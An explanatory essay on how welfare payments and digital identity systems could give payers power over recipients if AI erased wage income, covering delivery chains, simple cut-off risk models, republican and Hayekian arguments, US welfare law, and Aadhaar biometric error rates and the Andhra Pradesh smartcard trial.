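# Welfare payments and digital identity as sources of power if wages disappear

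## How a welfare payment reaches a person

A transfer is a payment a person receives without selling work or goods in return. Pensions, child allowances, and unemployment and disability benefits are all transfers. Most adults of working age rely mainly on income from wages or self-employment, and turn to transfers when that income stops or falls short. Many governments now pay transfers through digital systems, which typically combine an official list of people, an electronic identity check and a payment into a bank or mobile account.

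Some economists and AI developers think AI could replace so much human work that labour income would shrink drastically or disappear. Transfers would then have to support most of the population, and the people who ran them could gain power over those who lived on them. How much power they gained would depend on who could stop a payment, whose payments they could stop, and how quickly a wrongly stopped payment could be restored.

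Specialists call this machinery a delivery system. The term covers the whole chain that turns an entitlement into spendable money.

### The path of one monthly payment

The World Bank's *Sourcebook on the Foundations of Social Protection Delivery Systems* is a manual on how countries build and run welfare delivery chains. A summary chapter, *Overview of the Delivery Systems Framework* (2022), divides the chain into four stages that it says virtually all programmes share: assess, enrol, provide and manage. For example, an unemployed welder might be due $500 on the first of every month.

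A person must first get onto the register, the official list that records who exists, what status they hold and which payments they may receive. A clerk takes her name, date of birth, address, household and income, and often a fingerprint or a photograph of her face. Staff then run a deduplication check, comparing her details with everyone else's to see whether she has already enrolled under another name. The clerk can refuse to open a record because a document is missing, and the agency may never have told her district that the programme exists. According to the World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025), nearly half of low- and middle-income countries now have such registers. But registration does not guarantee payment. Lebanon registered half its population within two months, and by May 2024 it had paid cash to 93,600 households.

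Authentication means checking that the person present is the one recorded in the register. A clerk, bank agent or shopkeeper with a scanner compares the recipient's card, PIN, fingerprint or face with a stored copy. If they don't match, she gets nothing that day, even though nobody has questioned her entitlement. She may have to pass this check every month, since the World Bank lists authentication during payment among the uses of ID systems.

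A caseworker, or software that the agency runs, then compares her file with the programme's rules. This eligibility decision needs more data than any other step: income, assets, age, who lives with her, and perhaps tax and employment records from other departments. The agency can reject her, award a smaller sum, or make the payment depend on how she behaves, which is called conditionality. It also rechecks her eligibility at intervals and can remove her from the programme. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash transfer to every member of a society, without a means test or a work requirement. It would make this step much smaller, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as a member.

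*Overview of the Delivery Systems Framework* distinguishes the unit that a programme assists, which may be a whole household, from the "designated recipient" who collects the money. If the welder's husband is the designated recipient, he too can withhold the money.

Once the agency has approved an applicant, its finance staff add her name, payment amount and account number to the month's payment file and send the file to the treasury or a bank. The staff can stop her payment by leaving her line out, and the treasury can stop every payment in the file by holding it back.

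The money is paid into an account at a bank, a post office or a mobile-money company. Financial regulators require these firms to identify their customers, so the firm also asks for proof of identity, and it can refuse to open the account or freeze it later. More and more recipients are paid this way. The World Bank reports that electronic payments in Ethiopia reached 18,000 households in 2015 and more than 1.1 million by 2024. In Zambia, recipients in towns can choose among several competing payment providers, which presumably makes a refusal by any one of them less harmful.

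When the recipient goes shopping, a card network or app operator needs her credentials and the details of the sale, and can decline the payment. That power hardly matters if she can withdraw cash, but it matters a lot if her benefit comes as purpose-limited money, which works only for certain goods, shops, places or dates.

If the $500 never arrives, she can complain to the agency, ask for a formal review or go to court. Whoever hears the case needs a record of what happened and why, and they can reject her complaint or leave it undecided. World Bank course material assigns grievances to the same case-management systems that monitor whether recipients meet their conditions, so the office she is complaining about may hold the evidence she needs. *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection*, a study of how citizens hold such programmes to account, describes complaints procedures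 as the default remedy but poorly suited to many problems. It recommends a mix of individual and collective channels.

Depending on the country, one ministry may do nearly all of these jobs, or a dozen agencies and contractors may share them. The World Bank's framework does not prescribe a particular division.

### Levers, and why a payment stops

A lever is a step in the delivery system at which someone can stop or reduce a person's income, or attach terms to it. Every step in the welder's case is a lever, including the appeal, since an official who delays it prolongs whatever went wrong before. The World Bank encourages governments to connect registers, identity systems and administrative records so that they can pay people quickly in a crisis. These connections also extend the reach of some levers, because a changed entry in one office can stop a payment in another.

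The ability to stop a payment doesn't mean that anyone has used it for political reasons. If the welder's account is empty on the first of the month, that could have at least three causes.

A woman's welfare payment may fail to arrive because of an error, such as a fingerprint that didn't scan or a clerk who mistyped her account number. The agency's own rules entitle her to the money, and an honest official who saw the facts would pay her. Refusing or failing to pay someone who is entitled is called an exclusion error.

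The decision could be a correct application of the law, for example if the recipient earned $40 over the legal limit in March. An appeal will then probably confirm it, even if the law is harsh, and she would need the legislature to change the law.

Someone may also have deliberately stopped the money for political reasons, because of how she votes, what she published or which group she belongs to, or to frighten others. The official reason will usually look like an error or a rule, so the political motive is hard to prove from a single case. Investigators need to look for patterns, such as whether stopped payments cluster among opponents of the government, whether officials enforce a neglected rule only in certain districts, and whether mistakes that hurt one group take longer to fix.

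The categories sometimes overlap. A legislature can write a rule to hurt a minority, and caseworkers will then apply it as written. A government can also discover an accidental error and leave it uncorrected because it likes the result. In both cases, people the recipient never meets make the political choice.

An individual cut-off stops the income of a chosen person or group while others go on being paid. A general cut lowers or stops payments for all recipients at once. An individual cut-off is possible only if someone can pick out the welder, or at least people like her, from the register. A budget vote is enough for a general cut, so even a completely anonymous payment system would not protect against it.

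Payments can in effect be cut for everyone without a vote. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka point out that a UBI fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. They expect owners of capital to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own returns. Recipients would then fall further behind each year, even though their payments continued.

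### AI and employment in late 2026

So far, wages have not come close to disappearing. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. For 2027, professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed expect unemployment to average 4.3%, and the Congressional Budget Office expects 4.5%.

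In occupations exposed to AI, hiring has weakened, mostly for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used US payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. By June 2026, employment in the more exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, and attributed this to longer job searches rather than to workers leaving or losing their jobs faster.

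It is still unclear how much of this AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the gap they find shrinks once they account for education. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. At the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute about half of the overall decline in job finding since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI.

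Labour's share of US income fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), continuing a long slide from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). But the share had already dropped to somewhere around 54% to 57% in the 2010s, before generative AI, so most of the fall needs another explanation.

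Goldman Sachs economists think AI could displace up to 9% of US workers during the transition, with the larger effects coming after 2027 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The 69 economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI by 2030 can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks. In that scenario, the median economist expected 55% of US adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and attributed about half the decline to AI. The survey closed in February 2026, so the 14% doesn't reflect AI systems released since.

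*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, gives more dramatic figures. In its extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030. Unemployment reaches almost 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2% while output rises by about a third, according to figures that the website The State of AI takes from the paper. Together, these changes leave total pay about what it would have been without AI. That would be bad for people out of work and for anyone hoping to share in the growth, but most people would still earn a living.

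To get labour's share down to nothing, one has to assume something stronger. Growiec and colleagues model the thinking that goes into production, S, as a blend of human work H and AI:

S = (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how well AI can stand in for people. If ω is below zero, production needs both, so scarce human work limits output however much AI the economy adds, and labour keeps a stable share of income. If ω is above zero, AI can perform every essential task alone, and labour's share tends to zero as AI multiplies. In the model, labour also keeps a stable share if even some essential tasks still need a person. The result that labour's share disappears therefore follows from assuming that AI can replace people in every essential task. Even then, a share near zero in a vastly richer economy could leave some people with wages.

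Nobody has observed that degree of substitution across an economy, and most of the forecasts above predict far less. The loss of labour income is therefore an assumption, which the employment data of 2026 do not establish. It is reasonable to examine because several serious researchers consider it possible and delivery systems take years to build.

### Who would pay instead of employers

The state would normally pay a universal basic income (UBI). Advocates of UBI include AI executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. *From innovation to inequality* (White, 2025) describes his involvement in a US trial of unconditional payments of $1,000 a month. No country has adopted a permanent UBI. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were almost evenly split on it, with 37.4% for and 38.2% against, and much preferred retraining.

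Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could fund a UBI worth 11% of GDP once AI made automated tasks five to six times as productive as existing automation does, assuming the public captures 15% of the returns on AI capital. If the public captured about 33%, three times would be enough. Nayebi also finds that a UBI becomes easier to fund when a few firms dominate AI, because their profits are larger. A government that relied on those profits would have a reason to tolerate the firms' dominance.

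The state also pays means-tested benefits, funded by taxes or social insurance contributions, and it could expand them. However, *UBI was already justified* (2026), an advocacy piece from the Basic Income Earth Network, argues that AI may hurt people in ways such schemes miss, such as when a freelance designer loses her contracts but never registers as unemployed.

If people received dividends from a public fund, the fund would be the payer, under whatever law governs it. The Basic Income Earth Network proposes a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. The new fund's money would come from stakes in AI firms that receive public support and from fees on their use of power, land and water. The survey by Growiec and colleagues describes two related proposals. Larsen and colleagues want governments to auction permits to build robots and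 computing capacity and distribute the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend", which would make the state the payer. Under universal basic capital, proposed in different versions by Garman and by Korinek and Lockwood, each person would hold, but could not sell, a claim on company profits. The money would come from the companies, probably through a fund. Whether owning such a claim is safer than receiving a transfer depends on the safeguards.

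Companies could also pay people directly or through charities. Two US nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, run an "AI Dividend" that gives $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who lost pay or jobs to AI. They hope to expand it by persuading AI companies to donate. The Basic Income Earth Network likes the aim but not the dependence on corporate goodwill. That dependence is a risk for recipients because donors can stop giving without breaking any promise to them.

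Computing credits are the least developed option. A company would give each person the right to use a certain amount of its AI capacity, or perhaps to sell that right. The survey by Growiec and colleagues discusses taxes and permits for computing power at length but includes no scheme of this kind. The company would issue the credits and run the only machines that accept them, so unless people could sell their credits freely, it would control both their income and what they could spend it on.

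## Why losing wages changes a recipient's bargaining position

A worker can often ignore a benefits official she quarrels with, because most of her money comes from an employer. Losing her wages would weaken her bargaining position in two ways. First, she would depend on the transfer for food and rent, so she could no longer ignore a threat to stop it. Second, the payer, usually a state, would no longer need her work, taxes or military service, so she would have little to withhold in return.

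Either change can happen without the other. An unemployed person already cannot live without the payer, but the state still depends on most of her neighbours and may want her back in a job. In a fully automated economy, the state would have no use for a shareholder's labour, but she could live on her dividends.

### What a cut-off costs with and without wages

A small model shows how much difference wages make. Let T be the monthly transfer, p the chance that the payer cuts a recipient off for dissent, and D the number of months before the money returns. The expected loss from speaking out is then

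p × D × T

How much that matters to her depends on her monthly wages w, her savings S and the monthly cost of subsistence c.

Two women, an electrician with a job and a welder without one, receive the same transfer and are thinking of joining a protest against the ministry that pays it. The size of the transfer comes from a published proposal, Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, which would tax land and company valuations. *Beyond Redistribution*, by the legal scholar Liu, says the fund would pay $13,500 a year after ten years, or $1,125 a month. The other numbers are assumptions. The electrician earns $3,000 a month, each woman has $2,000 saved, and subsistence costs $1,000 a month. A protester has a 5% chance of losing the transfer for six months.

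For both women, the expected loss is 0.05 × 6 × $1,125 = $337.50, which is about a ninth of the electrician's monthly wage and nearly a third of the welder's whole monthly income. This average understates the gap between them, because a protester has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $6,750.

If the ministry cuts off the electrician, she still earns $18,000 over the six months and needs $6,000 to live. The welder needs the same $6,000 and has $2,000, which runs out after two months. She ends up $4,000 short. In general, the shortfall is

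D × (c − w) − S

whenever that comes to more than zero. For anyone who earns more than subsistence it never does, however long the payer holds out.

For someone without wages, having payments restored quickly can be worth more than a lower chance of losing them. If p fell from 5% to 1%, the welder's expected loss would drop to $67.50, but a cut-off would still leave her $4,000 short. If the ministry had to restore payments within two months, her savings would just cover the gap.

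The model leaves out family, credit and charity, which would all reduce the harm, and it assumes that the ministry can't also get the electrician sacked. The real value of p is unknown, and estimating it would take evidence of how governments have behaved.

### Splitting the transfer among several payers

Suppose instead that n independent payers each send the welder an equal share, T/n, and each has the same chance p of stopping its share. Her expected loss is

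n × p × D × (T/n) = p × D × T

which is exactly what it was before. Splitting the money doesn't make protest any cheaper on average, but it does make a total loss much rarer. With one payer, the chance of losing everything is p. With n independent payers it is pⁿ, which for five payers and a p of 5% is about one in 3.2 million.

The welder could run out of money well before all five payers had stopped, though:

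| Payers that stop | Chance | Monthly income left | Shortfall over six months, before savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | $1,125 | None |
| One | 20.4% | $900 | $600 |
| Two | 2.1% | $675 | $1,950 |
| Three or more | 0.12% | $450 or less | $3,300 or more |

Her $2,000 covers her unless at least three payers stop, so her chance of running out is about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 with a single payer. But she is more likely to lose some money, because there is a 23% chance that at least one payer stops. Someone who can't spare even $225 a month might find five payers more intimidating than one.

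The calculation also depends heavily on the payers being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single order stops all five at once, perhaps because they all consult the same register. The welder's chance of running out rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared order. Five banks that follow one ministry's list therefore count as one payer in this calculation. Having more payers also wouldn't help if a legislature lowered the amount for everyone.

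Wages protect the electrician in the same way, because her employer and the ministry are separate payers. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this kind of separation to defend private property. In a passage from *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), reprinted by the free-market foundation FEE (2015), he argues that people can decide what to do with their lives only because many independent owners control the means of production. He concedes that private economic power can coerce people, but he thinks it never controls a person's whole life. He approvingly quotes the saying that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation".

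In the model, such a state pays both w and T, so the electrician again has only one payer. A state that paid everyone's transfers after wages had disappeared would also be the only payer, even if it hadn't nationalised any factories. Hayek was attacking central planning, and large welfare states have since existed for decades without starving their critics. But most of their citizens had wages, so their record isn't enough to tell what would happen if wages disappeared.

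Even many payers may not be enough to protect a recipient. In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, the philosopher Widerquist (2013) describes a student who comes home to Nevada and finds that a "Big Casino", made up of many small houses, owns everything in the state. Each owner points out that he is free to leave their house, but he can eat only if he works for one of them. Widerquist concludes that a choice of masters is not freedom. Similarly, five payers with different politics protect the welder from losing everything over one opinion, but if all five demand the same loyalty pledge, she loses all of T by refusing it.

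Widerquist defines freedom as "the power to say no", meaning the effective power to accept or refuse cooperation with other people. That power requires unconditional access to enough resources to live on. He therefore supports a basic income that at least covers basic needs, so that nobody is at the mercy of an individual, a class, a system or a state.

It is harder to see how a basic income would protect anyone from the state that pays it. The student had hoped to homestead land and raise sheep, which would have fed him without anyone approving a monthly payment. A basic income replaces the land with money that somebody has to keep sending. Widerquist regards this money as compensation that property owners owe people without property. On that view, the welder would have a strong complaint if the payments stopped, but the state could stop them just as easily.

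### Power that nobody uses

If p is zero, so is the expected loss. Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US party) would still call the welder unfree if an official could raise p whenever he liked. They define domination as exposure to someone else's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the idea to the Roman word *dominatio*, the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master. A kind master may never beat his slave, but only because he chooses not to. Similarly, a caseworker who always approves the welder's file still dominates her if he could reject it without giving a reason.

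People may censor themselves even where no official has ever stopped a payment, so a low count of payments stopped for political reasons could mean that officials are restrained or that recipients are careful about what they say.

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) also worried most about officials. He thought people had little to fear from general laws passed by a majority, and much to fear from the rulers appointed to carry them out. His view fits cases where an official cuts off one person's payments, but it seems to underestimate the danger of general cuts. For someone with no other income, a law that halves everyone's payments could do as much damage as a hostile caseworker. Widerquist similarly thinks Pettit's theory misses threats that are impersonal or that follow the rules.

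In the 1960s, American law gave recipients little protection from either officials or legislatures. Reich (1964) argued in *The New Property* that government had become a major source of people's wealth through benefits, jobs, licences and contracts. Courts often treated these as gifts, to which the government could attach almost any condition. A New York court, for example, upheld a decision to deny an old man welfare because he insisted on sleeping in a barn on a pile of rags. In Chicago, investigators arrived in the middle of the night at the homes of families on aid and looked in closets and under beds for men who weren't supposed to be living there. The families had a constitutional right against unreasonable searches, but Reich thought that people who feared losing their subsistence were unlikely to assert it.

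One of Reich's cases is close to an example of benefits being cut off for dissent. Ephram Nestor moved to the United States in 1913, and from 1936 to 1955 he and his employers paid into Social Security, the federal pension system. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation and ended old-age benefits for people deported on that ground. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and soon stopped the payments to his wife, who had stayed in the country. In *Flemming v. Nestor*, the Supreme Court upheld the decision by five votes to four, holding that Nestor had no "accrued property right" in his pension. Congress had written the political ground into the law, so officials broke no rule by stopping the payments.

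Reich took his conclusion from the framers of the US Constitution: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He wanted the law to treat benefits as rights, with a fair hearing before anyone could take them away and perhaps compensation if public policy required their removal. The Supreme Court later adopted part of this in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, ruling that states must offer welfare recipients an in-person hearing before cutting them off (Resnik 2020, *Constituting Security and Fairness*).

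*A New New Property*, a law review article written about half a century after Reich's, argues that procedural rights have been largely ineffective, especially for people on low incomes, and that legislatures have repeatedly cut antipoverty programmes. Hearings offer little protection against such cuts.

### When the state needs its people less

How often a government uses its power over recipients depends partly on what it would lose by doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people reasonably well largely because they depend on them, and that AI could remove much of this dependence even if nobody planned it.

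Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on its people's work benefits when they are healthy, skilled and productive. They think the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build public schools and extend political rights, and that similar pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. If AI systems produced most of the output, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and the government would have less reason to invest in its people.

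Governments, even dictatorships, also need people to enforce their decisions. Soldiers and police may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and clerks and judges can soften a harsh law when they apply it. Automated surveillance, weapons and administration would leave fewer people who could refuse, and would make protests easier to predict and shut down.

Welfare payments would replace the lost income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could worsen people's loss of political power. People who had lost their economic influence over the state would depend on it for money, which would give the state leverage over them. Even a universal basic income that met everyone's basic needs could therefore leave people with less power than they had as workers.

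This argument is theoretical, and its closest real-world comparison is states that live on oil revenue, though even those need people as soldiers and officials. It also has a gap, because being needed doesn't by itself protect anyone. Roman masters, for example, needed their slaves' labour. Workers gain leverage when they can withhold something, such as by striking, emigrating or refusing to pay tax. People can lose that leverage to AI only if they already have it, so workers with strong unions would lose more than workers under a dictatorship that already bans strikes.

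The state would still depend on the AI firms that paid its taxes, so the owners of those firms might gain much of the bargaining power that workers had lost.

### Employers, pensioners and the vote

A basic income can also reduce dependence. An employee who can't afford to quit is exposed to her boss's power much as the welder is exposed to her caseworker's. *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* (Breen 2017) reports that Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett believe a free labour market, existing regulation and a basic income that makes quitting affordable are together enough to counter domination by employers, though "workplace republicans" disagree. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) notes that some republicans also prefer a universal payment because they regard benefit bureaucracies as a threat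 in their own right.

In the model, a basic income helps the electrician against employers, up to a point. Her wages and the basic income each protect her if she loses the other, so she is safest with both. If her wages then disappear for good, she depends on a single payer again and no longer has an employer from whom the basic income could free her.

Liu adds that a basic income would leave ownership of technology concentrated. It might also encourage companies to automate faster, because they could count on the state to support the people they displaced. If so, workers could become entirely dependent on the state sooner, even though a basic income frees them from their employers.

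Pensioners are a more serious problem for the argument. Public pensions are the main income of many retired people in rich countries. Most pensioners have no job to strike from, and no army wants to recruit them. The argument implies that they should be politically weak, yet politicians are nervous about cutting pensions because pensioners are numerous and vote.

One reply is that pensioners vote in states that still need workers. These states have reasons to maintain elections and courts for everyone, including pensioners. Workers also have reasons to defend pensions, since they expect to draw one later and might otherwise have to support their parents. And many pensioners own homes and savings built up from wages, which in the model means a large S. An adult who had never earned a wage would probably have much less to fall back on.

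This reply shows that the strength of today's pensioners is weak evidence about a society without wages, but not that votes stop mattering once labour is no longer needed. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's, even though nobody needs her labour. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, recipients would make up nearly the whole electorate and should be better placed than today's pensioners to defeat a general cut.

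That holds only as long as elections decide who governs. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue formally but lose much of their meaning. No government has yet been able to do without its people's work, so nobody knows whether they are right.

Votes protect a recipient less when the government cuts off one person than when it cuts everyone's benefits. Nestor had earned a pension in a democracy that needed workers, but the large number of pensioners who could vote didn't help him. Congress could stop his benefits without touching anyone else's, and few voters were likely to defend a deported former communist.

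If people would lose leverage along with their wages, the best time to bargain is while they still have both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid AI progress, argues that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. But a government could sign such an agreement while it needed workers and break it once it no longer did. The agreement would be worth little unless it made payments physically or legally hard to stop, even for the government that had promised them.

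## How biometric identity checks work, whom they exclude and what they save

Before an agency pays someone, it has to check that she is the person on its register and that she isn't on it twice. Passwords and PINs work badly where many people can't read, so governments have turned to biometrics (measurements of the body). Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, cite a 2013 count of at least 230 programmes in more than 80 countries that identified or paid people this way.

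Much of the best evidence comes from India, which began rolling out its Aadhaar system in 2010. Aadhaar gives each person a number linked to her fingerprints, irises and photograph, and the government has issued about 1.3 billion of these numbers.

### Enrolment, deduplication and authentication

To enrol someone in Aadhaar, an operator photographs their face and scans all ten fingers and both irises. Software turns each image into a template, which is a compact numerical description. A fingerprint template records where the ridges end or fork. A face template is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from the photograph. An iris template describes the texture around the pupil. World, a private identity project, also scans irises.

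Two scans of the same finger never give quite the same template, because the dryness of the skin and the angle of the finger vary. The software therefore scores how similar two templates are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold.

In deduplication, an honest applicant should match nobody already on the register. In authentication, an honest recipient should match her own stored template.

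Different biometric checks fail for different people. Manual work and old age wear down fingerprints, eye disease can interfere with iris scans, and faces change over time, so they match old photographs less well. An agency that relies on fingerprints alone will therefore refuse manual workers and older people more often than office workers.

### One threshold and two kinds of error

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two scans of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the similarity threshold for a match lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

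A hypothetical scanner illustrates the size of the trade-off. Scans of two different people score 20 points on average when compared, and two scans of the same person score 80. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Expected false matches against a billion records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 740 | 0.13% | 1.35 million |
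| 60 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% | 32,000 |
| 70 | 1 in 3.5 million | 16% | 287 |

A threshold of 50 might be good enough for authentication. A thief with a stolen card would have a 1 in 740 chance of passing, and the scanner would reject about the same share of honest recipients. It would be useless for deduplication, because each new applicant would match more than a million strangers. At a threshold of 70, each applicant would still match 287 strangers, and the software would miss 16% of the people trying to enrol twice.

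Each error also hurts different people in authentication than in deduplication. In authentication, a false non-match denies an entitled person her money, while a false match lets an impostor collect it. In deduplication, a false match blocks an honest newcomer, while a false non-match lets someone enrol twice. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches, so honest people are less likely to be blocked when they enrol but more likely to be refused when they collect.

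Combining ten fingerprints and two iris scans makes accidental matches far rarer. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, measured the rate when 84 million people were enrolled. Someone enrolling for the first time had a 0.057% chance of falsely matching another person, according to slides by Nadhamuni, then the agency's head of technology.

That chance grows with the register. If ξ is the chance that two different people match, the chance that a newcomer matches at least one of n records is, as the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, sets out,

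ρ(n) = 1 − (1 − ξ)ⁿ

When ξ is tiny, this is almost exactly n × ξ. The measured rate implies a ξ of about one in 147 billion, so a newcomer compared with a billion records should produce

1,000,000,000 × (1 / 147,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0068 false matches

or one false match for every 147 honest applicants. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* reported that the early rate meant about 570 manual reviews a day when the agency was enrolling a million people daily. With a billion people on the register, the same pace would mean about 6,800. Over the whole climb from zero to a billion, the software would have flagged roughly 3.4 million honest people.

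*Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (Mathews, 2016) calculated that 1 person in 121 would falsely match someone else in a population of 1.2 billion, a rate it called far too high. UIDAI's reply, *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), accused Mathews of serious mathematical errors and called the problem "non-existent". But the Centre for Internet and Society's *Glaring Errors in UIDAI's Rebuttal* quotes the agency's own earlier statement that the false positive rate "grows linearly with the database size", which is the only assumption the calculation needs. Mathews seems to be right about the arithmetic. That doesn't mean the agency turned away 1 person in 121, because its staff can review flagged applications by hand. The harm depends on how often they get it wrong.

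UIDAI (2012) said that its software caught 99.965% of duplicates. According to a note in Nadhamuni's slides, the duplicates in the test seemed to have better images than the population as a whole, so the true detection rate was probably somewhat lower. UIDAI also said that staff checked by hand the 0.14% of people whom the biometric system could not uniquely identify. In a population of a billion, that is 1.4 million people.

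### How many people a small failure rate refuses

Authentication errors are much more common because recipients authenticate so often. About 330 million people regularly use Aadhaar to collect food rations, according to a survey cited in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022), a review by the same three economists. If each of them tried once a month and the system wrongly refused 1%, it would turn away 3.3 million entitled people a month.

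The harm depends on whether the same people fail the check each time. If 1% of recipients failed at random each month, each would have about an 11% chance of missing at least one payment in a year, and hardly anyone would miss several in a row. If the same 3.3 million people with worn fingertips failed every month, they would get nothing all year. An agency that reported only its average failure rate would publish 1% in both cases.

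The welder without wages in the earlier example had enough savings for two months. She could get through a random scan failure, and trying another finger would probably fix it. If her scans kept failing, she would have no money by the third month unless somebody could pay her without a scan.

Recipients can also fail the check for reasons that a better fingerprint reader wouldn't fix. Some have no Aadhaar number, or have one that no clerk has linked to their benefit record, a step Indian officials call "seeding". Others live where the scanner can't get a network connection.

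### What governments hope to save

In poor countries, officials often steal welfare money on its way to recipients. Case studies cited by Muralidharan and colleagues put this "leakage" as high as 70% to 85% of the funds.

Rich countries lose money to impostors too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. That estimate includes money paid to people who lied about their own work, whom a perfect identity check would have approved.

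The Labor Department's inspector general came closer to measuring identity fraud in 2022, flagging $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments. These involved Social Security numbers that were used in several states, belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, or were linked to suspicious email addresses. Identity checks could have stopped much of this, but comparing claims with death and prison records would have caught part of it without face scans.

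The 2022 review by Muralidharan and colleagues separates identity fraud, in which someone collects benefits in the name of a person who doesn't exist or isn't there, from what it calls "quantity fraud", in which a dealer gives a correctly identified customer less than she is owed. Biometrics can plausibly stop identity fraud but do little about quantity fraud. They also can't fix a bad eligibility decision, since a wealthy household listed by mistake can still pass a fingerprint check.

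The review gives the diversion of subsidised cooking gas as an example of a problem that suits the technology. Sellers diverted the gas to businesses mainly through fake customer accounts, and a study by Barnwal found that authenticated payments reduced this diversion by 15% to 19%.

### The smartcard trial in Andhra Pradesh

Whether these savings reach recipients is a separate matter, and two large experiments gave very different answers. The first tested biometric smartcards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, on pensions and on a public works scheme that promises every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. (The works scheme pays wages, so it isn't strictly a transfer, but the payment problems are similar.)

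Under the old system, workers collected their pay at post offices, often far from home. Many who couldn't read gave their passbooks to the local official who supervised the work, and he withdrew the cash for them. He could report that a worker had earned 150 rupees when she had earned 100, hand her 90, and keep 60. He could also claim wages in the names of people who had done no work and didn't know about the claim.

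The smartcards made this harder. A bank's contractor hired a woman from the worker's village to operate a payment device. The worker put her card into the device, which selected one of her fingers at random and compared its print with the record on the card. If they matched, the operator paid the worker, and the device printed a receipt and sometimes announced the amount in Telugu, the local language.

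Muralidharan and colleagues persuaded the government to introduce the cards in random order. In an area with about 19 million people, a lottery assigned 112 sub-districts to get the cards early and 45 to wait. After two years the researchers surveyed households in both groups.

Workers in the early group spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and got their money about six to ten days sooner. Their earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same, so officials had evidently been taking the difference. The researchers estimate that leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points in the works scheme, a 41% reduction, and by 2.8 points in pensions. The reduction in the works scheme was worth $38.5 million a year, over nine times what the new system cost.

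Access also improved. The share of households reporting work on the scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points from 42%. The researchers attribute this to officials organising more real work because they could no longer claim wages for imaginary work. In each programme, at least 90% of recipients who had used the new system preferred it.

Biometrics explain only some of these gains. Payments became faster throughout the villages that switched, even for people without cards, so the speed probably came from moving the cash into the village. Only people with cards received the extra money. The comparison between people with and without cards wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

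The state also never made the cards compulsory in practice. Even after two years, only about half of payments in the early group used the new system, and recipients without a card still got cash from the same operator, who recorded it on paper. The trial therefore tested biometrics with a generous fallback. It showed no sign that poor or vulnerable groups lost out, but comparing the distribution of outcomes in the two trial groups can't rule out losses for particular people.

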